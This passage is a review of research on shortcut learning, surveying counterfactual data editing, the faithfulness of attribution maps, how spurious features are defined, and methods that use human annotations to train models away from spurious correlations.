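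Consistency, the share of cases in which a model gets both the original and the edited version right, can show more than accuracy about how the model fails. On IMDb, the model got 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edits right. Its consistency was 77.8%, close to the 79% expected if mistakes on the two were unrelated. A test of grammatical analysis gave a different result. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words describe the talks. If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase describes how they demanded them. The parser, a program that works out such connections, got 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edits right. Unrelated mistakes would give a consistency of about 30%, but it was 17.3% because the parser tended to keep the same answer after the edit and so got only one version right. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it relied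 mostly on whether "with" usually goes with "demanded" or "talks" and made little use of the rest of the phrase. The same parser design scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark.

As with HANS, a good score rules out only the mistakes that someone thought to test for.

### Why training on edits helps less than hoped

Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT trained on reviews and their revisions also did better on new kinds of text than BERT trained on the same number of original reviews. On Amazon reviews, for example, its accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 80.0%. But for natural language inference, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* that adding edited examples helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make models worse on challenging test sets. They see no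 obvious value in paying crowdworkers to edit examples for training data if an edit takes as long as writing a new example.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the problem to the same cancellation that neutralised "horror", which affects every feature that editors leave unchanged, including core features. Suppose the premise mentions two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", and the label becomes contradiction. The word "two" now occurs once with each label, so training on this pair encourages a model to ignore it, even though changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction.

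They make this precise with a linear model in which each feature takes values around +μ for one label and −μ for the other, with random noise of variance 1. The core features together have a squared strength ‖μ‖² of 1, and so do the spurious ones. If the edits reverse all the core features, training recovers the ideal rule. If they reverse only some, with squared strength s, the unedited core features look just like spurious ones. When the spurious features then stop predicting the label, the model trained with edits has a larger error than one trained without them whenever

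s < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77.

In this setting, editors would have to cover more than three quarters of the core evidence for their edits to help.

Joshi and He tested the idea on real edits, which they sorted by type, such as inserting words or changing a number. They trained each RoBERTa model on 1,400 SNLI examples. A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary SNLI examples. On edits that added or removed a negation, the insertion model scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on ordinary examples. Training on more types of edit improved accuracy on MultiNLI, even with the number of examples fixed. Collecting more edits helped less, probably because workers kept making the same kinds of change. Edited data was better than ordinary data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

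Editing also strengthened a spurious correlation between negation and contradiction that was already in the original data, because workers often created contradictions by adding "no" or "not". On MultiNLI examples where a negated hypothesis does not contradict the premise, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edits and 63.3% after training on ordinary examples.

More varied rewriting is one possible remedy. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely instead of changing as little as possible. In some settings, training on these rewrites produced better sentiment classifiers than training on human edits.

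### People as judges of suspicious words

People can also do less work and judge only the words that a model already appears to use. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, narrow down the candidates in three steps:

1. Rank words by the average attention that a classifier gives them.
2. Compare the rankings on two datasets for the same task. A word such as "Spielberg", which matters for film reviews but not for restaurant reviews, becomes a suspect.
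3. Replace each suspect with words of similar meaning and see whether accuracy changes.

The third step is needed because the second would also flag "delicious", although the word is good evidence in a restaurant review. If a word's close synonyms work equally well, Wang and colleagues treat it as a core feature of that kind of text. In one negative product review, by contrast, changing "bread" to "loaf" made the classifier label the review positive.

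Human annotators then checked the resulting lists and confirmed shortcuts including "sitcom" and "recycled" for films and "ambiance" for restaurants. This check is needed because both automatic filters can make mistakes. Attention may not reflect what the model used, and a classifier can fail on a synonym only because that word was rare in its training data.

### Replacing the annotators with a language model

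Ravuru and Srivastava removed people from the process in UNMASK. GPT-4o reads training examples with their labels removed and proposes patterns, each written as short code that checks whether a text contains it. It proposed 625 patterns for MultiNLI. After removing duplicates and faulty code, the procedure keeps patterns that are associated with a label both in one part of the data and in another part held back for checking. It measures the strength of each association with an odds ratio, the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The ten highest-scoring patterns became the cues in the editing test, which confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

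The test confirmed every pattern for at least one model except the one with the largest odds ratio, 10.0, which combines a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. Models might not use this correlation because it occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so learning it would improve accuracy very little. Every example also contains a negation in the hypothesis, a much more common cue that both models did use. However, the test used only 27 edited examples, and BERT's confidence fell by an average of 7.4 points, about the same as the 7.9 points for negation in general. The result therefore leaves open whether the models used the pattern.

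The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence that a model can leave a correlation unused. One pattern paired "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. Removing it from 78 examples lowered BERT's confidence in a contradiction by about 7 points but had almost no effect on RoBERTa's. RoBERTa may have learned better ways to recognise a contradiction from its more extensive pretraining. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each effect measured in BERT as an upper limit on what a single pattern contributes.

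The automated judge, Qwen3-32B, replaces the people who checked the labels on Kaushik and colleagues' edited sentence pairs. On 1,350 examples chosen because people often disagree about them, it matched the majority of human annotators 80.3% of the time. A human reviewer checked 100 edits it had accepted and found that 94 had kept their label, including 45 of the 50 for natural language inference. The other five inference edits were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely". Such errors could still affect the results. If a tenth of the edits changed the label and the tested model's confidence rightly fell by 50 points on those, the average would fall by 5 points even if the model used no shortcut. The smallest effect the test confirmed for BERT was 6.7 points.

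GPT-4o also decides which patterns are spurious, and the lack of a human check is more serious here. For film reviews, it proposed words such as "superb" and "terrible" as spurious, although they are core features. The editing test found no reliance on any of the 13 patterns it could test, probably because each edit kept the sentiment and the model could read it from the rest of the text. GPT-4o made a similar mistake with a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the test did not catch it. Some of the proposed patterns were plausible shortcuts, such as mentions of religious or ethnic groups. But the largest effect, a fall of 67 points in BERT's confidence that a comment was toxic, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". The test correctly found that the model relies on insults, but most people would count an insult as part of what makes a comment toxic.

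## Does a mismatch with human evidence prove a shortcut?

Suppose a network's attribution map for a chest X-ray highlights a corner of the image, while a radiologist has outlined part of a lung. To conclude that the network takes a shortcut, one has to accept three premises:

1. The map shows what the network used.
2. The radiologist marked all the valid evidence.
3. Anything else the network used is spurious.

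Any of these can be false, so a mismatch alone does not prove a shortcut. A network can also misuse the evidence that people marked, so a match doesn't rule out a shortcut.

### Does the map show what the network used?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and one way to measure it is agreement with human evidence. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They advise against using human judgement to measure faithfulness because people don't know the model's reasoning, and wouldn't need an explanation if they did. They also advise against using human labels because an explanation must also account for the model's wrong answers, which may not have depended on the right evidence.

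They illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who used it would get better at spotting the model's mistakes, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

If a model takes a shortcut, a faithful attribution map will disagree with people, so a researcher who picks the method whose maps look most human may pick one that hides shortcuts. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that no method will be faithful for every input, because an explanation simplifies the model. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. Answering that requires models whose evidence we already know.

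### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on hand X-rays labelled by the patient's stage of growth, knee X-rays, and dog photographs labelled by breed. In each training set, they added a spurious signal to the images of one class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

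To check that a model relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to some other class:

spurious score = P(the model now answers with the signal's class).

They counted a model as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all three signals were below 0.1. They then compared the two models' attribution maps in three ways.

- **Known signal.** On pictures with the signal, how similar is the reliant model's map to an ideal map that highlights only the signal?
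- **Cause for concern.** On pictures without the signal, how similar are the reliant model's maps to the normal model's? If they are nearly the same, someone who inspects ordinary pictures gets no warning.
- **False alarm.** On pictures with the signal, how similar are the normal model's maps to the reliant model's, or to the ideal map?

Their similarity measure is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. They treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows how closely the maps resembled one that highlights only the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a picture. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network.

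| Method | Hands: model relies on tag | Hands: model ignores tag | Knees: relies | Knees: ignores | Dogs: relies | Dogs: ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

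The maps highlighted the tag whether the model relied on it or ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the model that ignored the tag were slightly closer to the ideal map than those of the model that relied on it. A person who saw a bright tag on such a map would learn very little about the model. None of the methods reliably showed when a model relied on the blur.

On hand X-rays without a tag, guided backpropagation gave the two models very similar maps (0.75), while the other three methods gave similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal a signal nobody is looking for, but with those three methods the two models' maps did differ. Developers would find that difference hard to use, because they usually have no clean model for comparison, and separately trained networks can differ for many reasons.

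The study also covered two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation uses example pictures of a concept that a person has chosen, such as tags, to measure how much the model's score for a class depends on that concept. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it missed the blur, and it can test only for concepts that someone has thought of. The other kind, which ranks the training pictures by their influence on a prediction, was informative only when the test picture contained the signal.

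Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings for the model that relied on a spurious signal.

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
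| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people warier, but no group clearly rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the people who saw concept activation did so with one. Explanations had seemed more helpful in the experiment with wolves and huskies, where most students mentioned the snow after seeing the explanations. But snow is easy to recognise as a background, and the students had also seen two mistakes that pointed to it.

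### Labels that only the artefact predicts

Planting a tag leaves one uncertainty. A model that relies on the tag may also use the bones, so nobody can say how much of the map the tag deserves. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed this uncertainty by making everything else useless:

1. Take photographs of two easily confused bird species and relabel them at random, so that the bird no longer predicts the label.
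2. Alter every picture that has the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring part of it or shifting its colours.
3. Train a network. Without the alteration it could expect only 50% accuracy, so a much higher score shows that it uses the alteration.
4. Compute the share of the attribution that falls in the region where the alteration can appear.

With s_i as the score of pixel i, that share is

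Σ |s_i| over the region / Σ |s_i| over the whole picture,

and it should be close to 100%. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy, but none of the five attribution methods consistently gave the region nearly all the attribution. The best was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. It gave 69% on average to regions that covered 40% of the picture, where random scores would have given 40%. The methods also tended to detect a watermark better than its absence, although its absence was the only evidence for the negative label.

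Zhou and colleagues got a clearer result on text. They assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The classifier was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have relied on the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. Models that first select some words and then classify from those alone were much better at identifying the articles, and most selected them almost perfectly. But when the researchers made the articles informative in only half of each review, these models also selected some articles from the other half, which would mislead anyone reading the selection.

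Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before interpreting a real model. The developer trains a model that is certain to use a known feature, then checks that the chosen interpretation method highlights that feature.

### Information that people cannot see in the maps

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) partially defend explanations. They point out that the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret. In a toy example, random maps scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, where ideal maps scored 1. They propose training a classifier to detect, from a single explanation, whether the model being explained relies on a spurious signal. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the classifier found nothing useful.

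For each planted signal, they trained 100 reliant networks and 100 normal ones on simple computer-generated shapes. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind and was tested on the other 30 of each. With integrated gradients, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and at least 98.7% on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it did almost as well with pictures from an unrelated class that did not contain the signal, although people could see nothing wrong in the maps for those pictures.

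So the maps can contain evidence of a shortcut that a person looking at them would miss. But the classifier had learned from many networks known to rely on the same signal, and a developer facing an unknown shortcut has no such examples. The result also comes only from toy pictures, and it does not make visual comparison with human evidence more reliable.

A mismatch is stronger evidence of a shortcut if the attribution method has worked in a test on a similar model. Without such a test, the attribution map may be wrong or too coarse, as the comparison with radiologists' outlines in CheXlocalize suggested. Asking a language model for a written explanation does not avoid this problem, because the explanation can omit the cue the model used.

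### Did people mark all the valid evidence?

Annotators leave out evidence because the instructions ask for only some of it, or because they overlook it. They also cannot mark evidence that people are unable to perceive. Networks can classify small photographs from a few pixels that look meaningless to people, and some medical signals are also invisible to people.

In the best-known example, Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks can predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical image, although human experts cannot perceive the signal. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) warn that such a signal could become a shortcut if race correlates with a diagnosis in the training data. But a network that can predict an attribute from an image does not necessarily use that attribute for another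 task.

In their own experiments, they trained one network to detect pleural effusion on X-rays in which the diagnosis almost always went with the patient's sex, and another on balanced data. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal features to predict the patient's sex. It did almost equally well on both, with an AUC of 0.924 for the first network and 0.909 for the second, yet the network trained on balanced data was far better at diagnosing its worst group. Finding an attribute inside a network is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it for the diagnosis.

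A network might also detect a valid early sign of disease that radiologists have not learned to recognise, and its map would then disagree with their outlines for a good reason. How likely this is depends on where the labels come from. When annotators label a film review as positive or negative by reading it, the evidence must be something that readers can notice. But when COVID-19 labels come from a laboratory test, the X-ray may contain evidence that no radiologist can see. A mismatch is therefore more suspicious for film reviews than for diagnoses confirmed by a test.

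Annotators' marks may not record the features they used. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people can lack access to the causes of their own judgements, and can give convincing reasons for choices that an experimenter has secretly switched. The marks are still useful for comparison with a model if the marked features are good evidence for the label, whether or not they prompted the annotator's answer. But the research is another reason not to treat the unmarked features as irrelevant.

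### What makes a feature spurious?

Even if the map is faithful and the marks are complete, researchers still have to decide whether the remaining features are spurious. They do this in at least three ways.

Under a causal definition, a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not make a positive review negative, so "pizza" is spurious. Under a stability definition, a feature is spurious if its correlation with the label does not hold in other settings. Under a purpose-based definition, a feature is spurious if the developer does not want the model to use it for the task.

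Eisenstein argues that the causal and stability views usually agree, because a link without a direct cause depends on how often two things occur together, which varies from place to place, while the meaning of a word like "amazing" rarely changes. But the two views can disagree. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. Brighter nights do not cause larger tides, but the phase of the moon affects both, and the link is stable enough to help predict tides. Chest drains are also a stable sign of a collapsed lung, and using them is a problem only because the system is meant to find undiagnosed patients.

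Bell and Wang examined how 287 machine learning papers justify calling a correlation spurious. A paper could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

People commonly call a correlation spurious because it does not generalise, is irrelevant to the task, or causes harm, but each reason leaves something unstated. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so "does not generalise" needs a list of the settings that matter. Relevance depends on the available labels. For example, in an ImageNet picture labelled "tench", the person holding the fish counts as background only because ImageNet has no label for anglers. A correlation can also cause harm even when it is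 real and stable. Minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so mentions of them correlate with toxic comments, but a filter that uses this correlation will remove innocent posts about those groups.

Human evidence is most relevant to the view that a model should use the same features a person would. Bell and Wang object to this view because visual perception differs between cultures and many developers want systems that outperform people. A feature that annotators did not mark is therefore not necessarily spurious. Deciding whether it is requires knowing what the model is for and where it will run.

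### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a much stricter position. They argue that in a task meant to test language understanding, no single word should reveal anything about the label. With two labels, that means

P(y | x_i) = 1/2 for every word x_i.

Even "amazing" fails this condition. A competent reader knows that the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so they do not judge a review by that word alone. The correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews accurately, but it is a problem when the aim is to find out whether a machine understands how people express sentiment.

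They also show why such correlations are so hard to avoid. Suppose that the people who collect the data start from balanced examples, but reject a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r. Among the examples they keep with that word, the positive share is

1 / (2 − r).

At r = 0.1 this is 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share unchanged but makes it easier to detect. If the word occurs n times and a share p of those occurrences are positive, a standard test statistic is

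z = 2√n · (p − 1/2).

For p = 0.526, a word that occurs 100 times has a z of about 0.5, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 occurrences, z is above 5, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. Gardner and colleagues applied a version of the test to SNLI and found many words with statistically significant links to a label, including "for" and "to" for the neutral label. Models had learned these links. When a classifier trained on SNLI received a single word as input, the average probability it gave a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher if the word was strongly linked to that label than if it was weakly linked.

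Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words across labels does not remove all shortcuts. Their toy dataset contains "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word occurs equally often with both labels, but a model could still memorise that "very good" is positive and then mislabel "not very good". Balancing word pairs as well would leave nothing in this dataset for a model to learn. In general, removing every correlation between word combinations and labels removes the shortcuts but also the information a model needs to do the task.

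Eisenstein objects that the condition applies equally to "pizza" and "amazing", although only one of them affects the label. Real language would also almost never meet the condition. To satisfy it in his toy grammar, reviewers would have to use negated and plain verbs equally often in positive and negative reviews.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that have no effect on the label from features that affect it but do not determine it alone, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. The word "not" is a feature of the second kind. A model should respond to it, because adding it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The model is using a shortcut if it treats "not" as a sign of contradiction whatever the rest of the sentence says.

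### Context that helps

The hardest features to classify are those that correlate with the label and are legitimately useful. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that people constantly fill gaps with likely assumptions. Someone who asks who the US president is, without mentioning a date, probably means the current one, but in a conversation about *The West Wing* the answer would be a fictional character. A model trained on a dataset without such regularities could not learn sensible defaults. Schwartz and Stanovsky also suggest that models should sometimes decline to answer or ask for more information when context is missing.

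The same problem arises with backgrounds in photographs. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and that the bird and the background provide independent evidence. Then

odds of a waterbird = (evidence from the bird) × (evidence from the background).

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water, so a water background multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 0.95/0.05 = 19. If a blurred outline favours a landbird by 10 to 1, the water changes the odds to 19 to 10 in favour of a waterbird. Waterbird is then the best available answer, and it will be right about two thirds of the time. If a sharp picture favours a landbird by 1,000 to 1, the water only reduces those odds to about 53 to 1, so the best answer is still landbird.

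A classifier can legitimately weigh the background in this way, provided the frequencies hold where it is used. In a region where both kinds of bird are equally common on water, the background gives no information about the bird, and the classifier would get the blurred bird wrong ten times out of eleven. An attribution map could highlight the water equally strongly in both regions. The difference between a shortcut and sensible use of context depends on whether the background overrules clear evidence from the bird, and whether the classifier will be used where the link between bird and background is different.

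### Four possible cases

A comparison with human evidence can thus come out in four ways.

| Map and human evidence | Shortcut? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Match | No | The deep network's high scores fall on the horse and rider, and removing the copyright tag hardly changes its output. |
| Match | Yes | A classifier and the annotators both pick out "amazing", but the classifier also answers "positive" for "far from amazing". |
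| Mismatch | Yes | The Fisher vector classifier's high scores fall on the copyright tag, and without the tag it no longer detects a horse. |
| Mismatch | No | A map highlights a hospital tag that the model ignores, or an insult that the annotators missed. |

A shortcut inside the marked region is the easiest to overlook, because the comparison with human annotations makes the model look sound. A map of locations cannot show how the model uses the evidence there. For example, a box drawn around a face can hide a model's reliance on hair. Better maps would not expose these shortcuts, but they would reduce false alarms caused by tags that the model ignores.

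### What confirms a suspicion

The most direct way to check for a shortcut is to edit the input and see how the prediction responds. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes two such tests. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label and checks that the prediction reverses too. After a mismatch, the natural choice is an invariance test of the unmarked feature, such as removing the tag. After a match, a sensitivity test, such as changing "amazing" to "far from amazing", can reveal a shortcut among the marked words.

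Adebayo and colleagues relied on such a test, using their spurious score to identify the faulty models before they looked at any map. The edit needs a control, because a model may react to any unnatural change. As a control, the COVID-19 study swapped random patches of the same size.

Some features are hard to edit, such as a patient's sex on an X-ray. Researchers can instead select test cases so that the feature no longer correlates with the label. The hip-fracture researchers did this by matching patients with and without a fracture on age, scanner and other recorded variables. If accuracy falls on such a test set, the model probably relied on a correlation that the matching removed, but the drop does not show which variable was involved.

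Another option is to compare the model with one trained to predict the suspected attribute. OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues introduced in a December 2025 paper, takes this approach. Like the shortcut score in the section on images, it measures how much the model agrees with the attribute network beyond what a network trained on balanced data explains. It compares the median attribution rank of each image region over the test set. It then shuffles the regions 10,000 times to estimate how much agreement chance would produce.

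Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in celebrity photographs, pleural effusion and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. When the training data strongly linked label and attribute, the agreement ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As they added more exceptions to this link in the photographs and X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose and the agreement fell, towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the photographs. The measure therefore tracked the networks' reliance on the attribute, unlike the test for readable attributes.

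The researchers also tested whether the regions OSCAR identified affected the answers. In a ResNet-50 trained on the celebrity photographs, they reduced the influence of the shortcut regions and increased the influence of regions related to hair colour. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffled weights left it at about 21%. On chest X-rays, the same change raised worst-group accuracy only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and in another network accuracy fell slightly. The evidence for the X-ray regions is much weaker, perhaps because the signs of sex are spread across the image and an effusion does not always appear in the same place.

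OSCAR needs no human outlines, and it can test for cues that people cannot see. But it depends on the quality of the attribution maps, requires aligned images, and provides only correlational evidence. It also needs labels for the attribute being tested, so someone has to suspect that attribute first.

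## Can human annotations train a model out of a shortcut?

People who can identify a shortcut can help remove it during training. They can mark the parts of an input that should not matter, judge a model's attribution maps, label each example's group, or provide pairs of images that differ only in the spurious feature. These annotations differ greatly in cost, and some are useless when the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation.

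### Marking what should not matter

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a loss that penalises a network for responding to features that people have marked as irrelevant. Let A_nd be 1 if people marked feature d of example n, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i².

- The first term is the usual classification loss. Here y_nk is 1 if k is the right label for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the network gives to label k.
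- The second term penalises large gradients, and multiplying by A_nd limits the penalty to the marked features.
- The third term discourages large parameters θ_i and is common in ordinary training.

Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be. Even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the input is far from the decision boundary.

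The penalty can work even when no training example breaks the spurious correlation. For a two-class linear classifier with score f = w_c·x_c + w_s·x_s, marking the spurious feature adds λ₁ · w_s² · tanh²(f/2) to the loss for each example, which is close to λ₁ · w_s² once the classifier is confident. Lowering this term shrinks the spurious weight, so the classifier has to fit the labels with the core feature. Standard training never reduces the spurious feature's share when the correlation has no exceptions.

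Ross and colleagues tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the digit determined the shade of the square. A standard network classified 99.6% of the training pictures correctly but only 55% of the test pictures, where the shades were random. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on ordinary digits. They had added the squares themselves, so the marks were complete and took no effort to produce.

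Another experiment measured how many marked pictures the method needs. Two rules classified small coloured pictures equally well, one using the four corners and the other using three pixels at the top. Without marks, networks always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made them switch to the other rule, but this took about 1,000 marked pictures, or 5% of the dataset. When every training batch included marked pictures, 50 were enough.

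The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose by the usual method of comparing accuracy on held-out data, because those data contain the same spurious correlation. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the first two terms of the loss about equally large. In their test, a value ten times too large or too small did little harm, but with a far larger value the network did no better than guessing.

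They also describe a version for when nobody knows which features to mark. It trains a network, marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another network, and repeats. A person then chooses among networks that reach similar accuracy in different ways. On Decoy MNIST, the second network recovered the accuracy lost to the grey squares.

### Correcting a model's explanations

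Marking thousands of inputs in advance takes a lot of work, and much of it may go to features that the model ignores. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, instead show a person the model's prediction and an explanation of it. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the error. The correction can then be added to training through the loss of Ross and colleagues, or through new examples that keep the label but randomly vary the irrelevant part.

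On clothing pictures with planted grey squares, accuracy was 48% without corrections. It rose to 82% with one new example per training picture, and to 85% with either three new examples or the penalty. A program that made no mistakes stood in for the human annotator in this experiment.

In their main application, the researchers trained a network to detect a disease in sugar beet leaves. They placed small discs of leaf on a nutrient gel and photographed them at many wavelengths of light. The network told healthy leaves from infected ones with 99% accuracy, but its attribution maps for infected leaves highlighted the gel, which did reflect light differently around those leaves. A biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers penalised gradients there, computing them with respect to a late layer of the network instead of the pixels.

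The corrected network was 95% accurate on the original pictures. To test whether it still relied on the gel, Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background of every test picture with a constant value.

| Replacement for the background | Standard network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the background in the training pictures | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole training pictures | 50% | 82% |

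The corrected network did better both times, but how much better depended heavily on the replacement. The researchers never got the network to ignore the background completely when they used ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves. They note that the approach relies on faithful explanations and correct feedback.

Lee and colleagues reduced the feedback to the yes-or-no question about each attribution map. Let M be the original map and M′ the map during further training, both scaled so that the highest score is 1. For each picture, their method adds to the usual loss a multiple of

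Σ M′ · (1 − M) if people answered yes,

Σ M′ · M if people answered no.

Suppose one spot scored 0.9 on the original map and 0.8 now. It adds 0.08 to the sum after a yes and 0.72 after a no. A yes therefore keeps the evidence where it was, and a no pushes it elsewhere. But a no doesn't show where the evidence should be, so a network that stops using the water on one side of a bird could start using the water on the other side.

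In a second version, people judge what individual units near the end of the network respond to. The researchers delete the units that respond to irrelevant things and retrain the last layer. For Waterbirds, they deleted 1,034 units.

Lee and colleagues collected answers from 5,893 people. They report better results on three datasets than 12 other methods, including some that need detailed outlines. On a set of about 45,000 ImageNet pictures, judgements on a tenth of the training pictures were enough.

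### Would random marks work as well?

A gain in accuracy after training on human evidence does not show that the evidence caused it. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) demonstrated this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* for networks that answer questions about pictures. Such networks often answer from the question alone. For example, if most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a network can answer most of them correctly without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this shortcut because its test questions have a different distribution of answers from its training questions.

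Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved results on this test by training networks to use the regions that people consider important. HINT penalises a network when its gradients rank the regions of a picture differently from how people rank them. SCR penalises a network when an unimportant region affects the right answer more than an important one. Shrestha and colleagues repeated both methods with human marks, with those marks inverted so that unimportant regions counted as important, and with random marks.

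| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard network) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Regions people consider important | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Regions people consider unimportant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The human marks made no measurable difference to accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss merely kept the networks from fitting the training answers so closely. With HINT and human marks, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9% on the training questions, and from 64.4% to 61.3% on an ordinary test in which the usual answers stayed the same. To check their explanation, they dropped the regions and added a loss that pushes the scores of all answers, including the right one, towards zero. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy.

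The human marks did have some effect on which regions the networks relied on. After training on them, the region that most influenced a right answer was among people's top three more often than after training on other marks. But it was in the top three for only 30% of HINT's right answers and 20% of SCR's.

This result is a serious objection to any claim that rests on accuracy alone. Ross and colleagues themselves mention that penalising all gradients can improve a network's performance on new data. Repeating the training with random marks would be an easy control, and would show how much of the gain on Decoy MNIST depended on marking the right pixels. The objection applies less to their coloured pictures, because marking the corners made networks adopt one particular alternative rule, which a general reduction in overfitting would not explain.

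### Labelling the groups

If people know what the spurious feature is, they can label it directly, which divides the training examples into groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where the sum covers the n_g examples in group g. If the loss is the error rate, standard training counts the loss of the background rule on Waterbirds as 0.05 and Group DRO counts it as 1.

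The algorithm trains on every group and increases the weights of groups whose loss has been high, because training only on the worst group at each step would be unstable.

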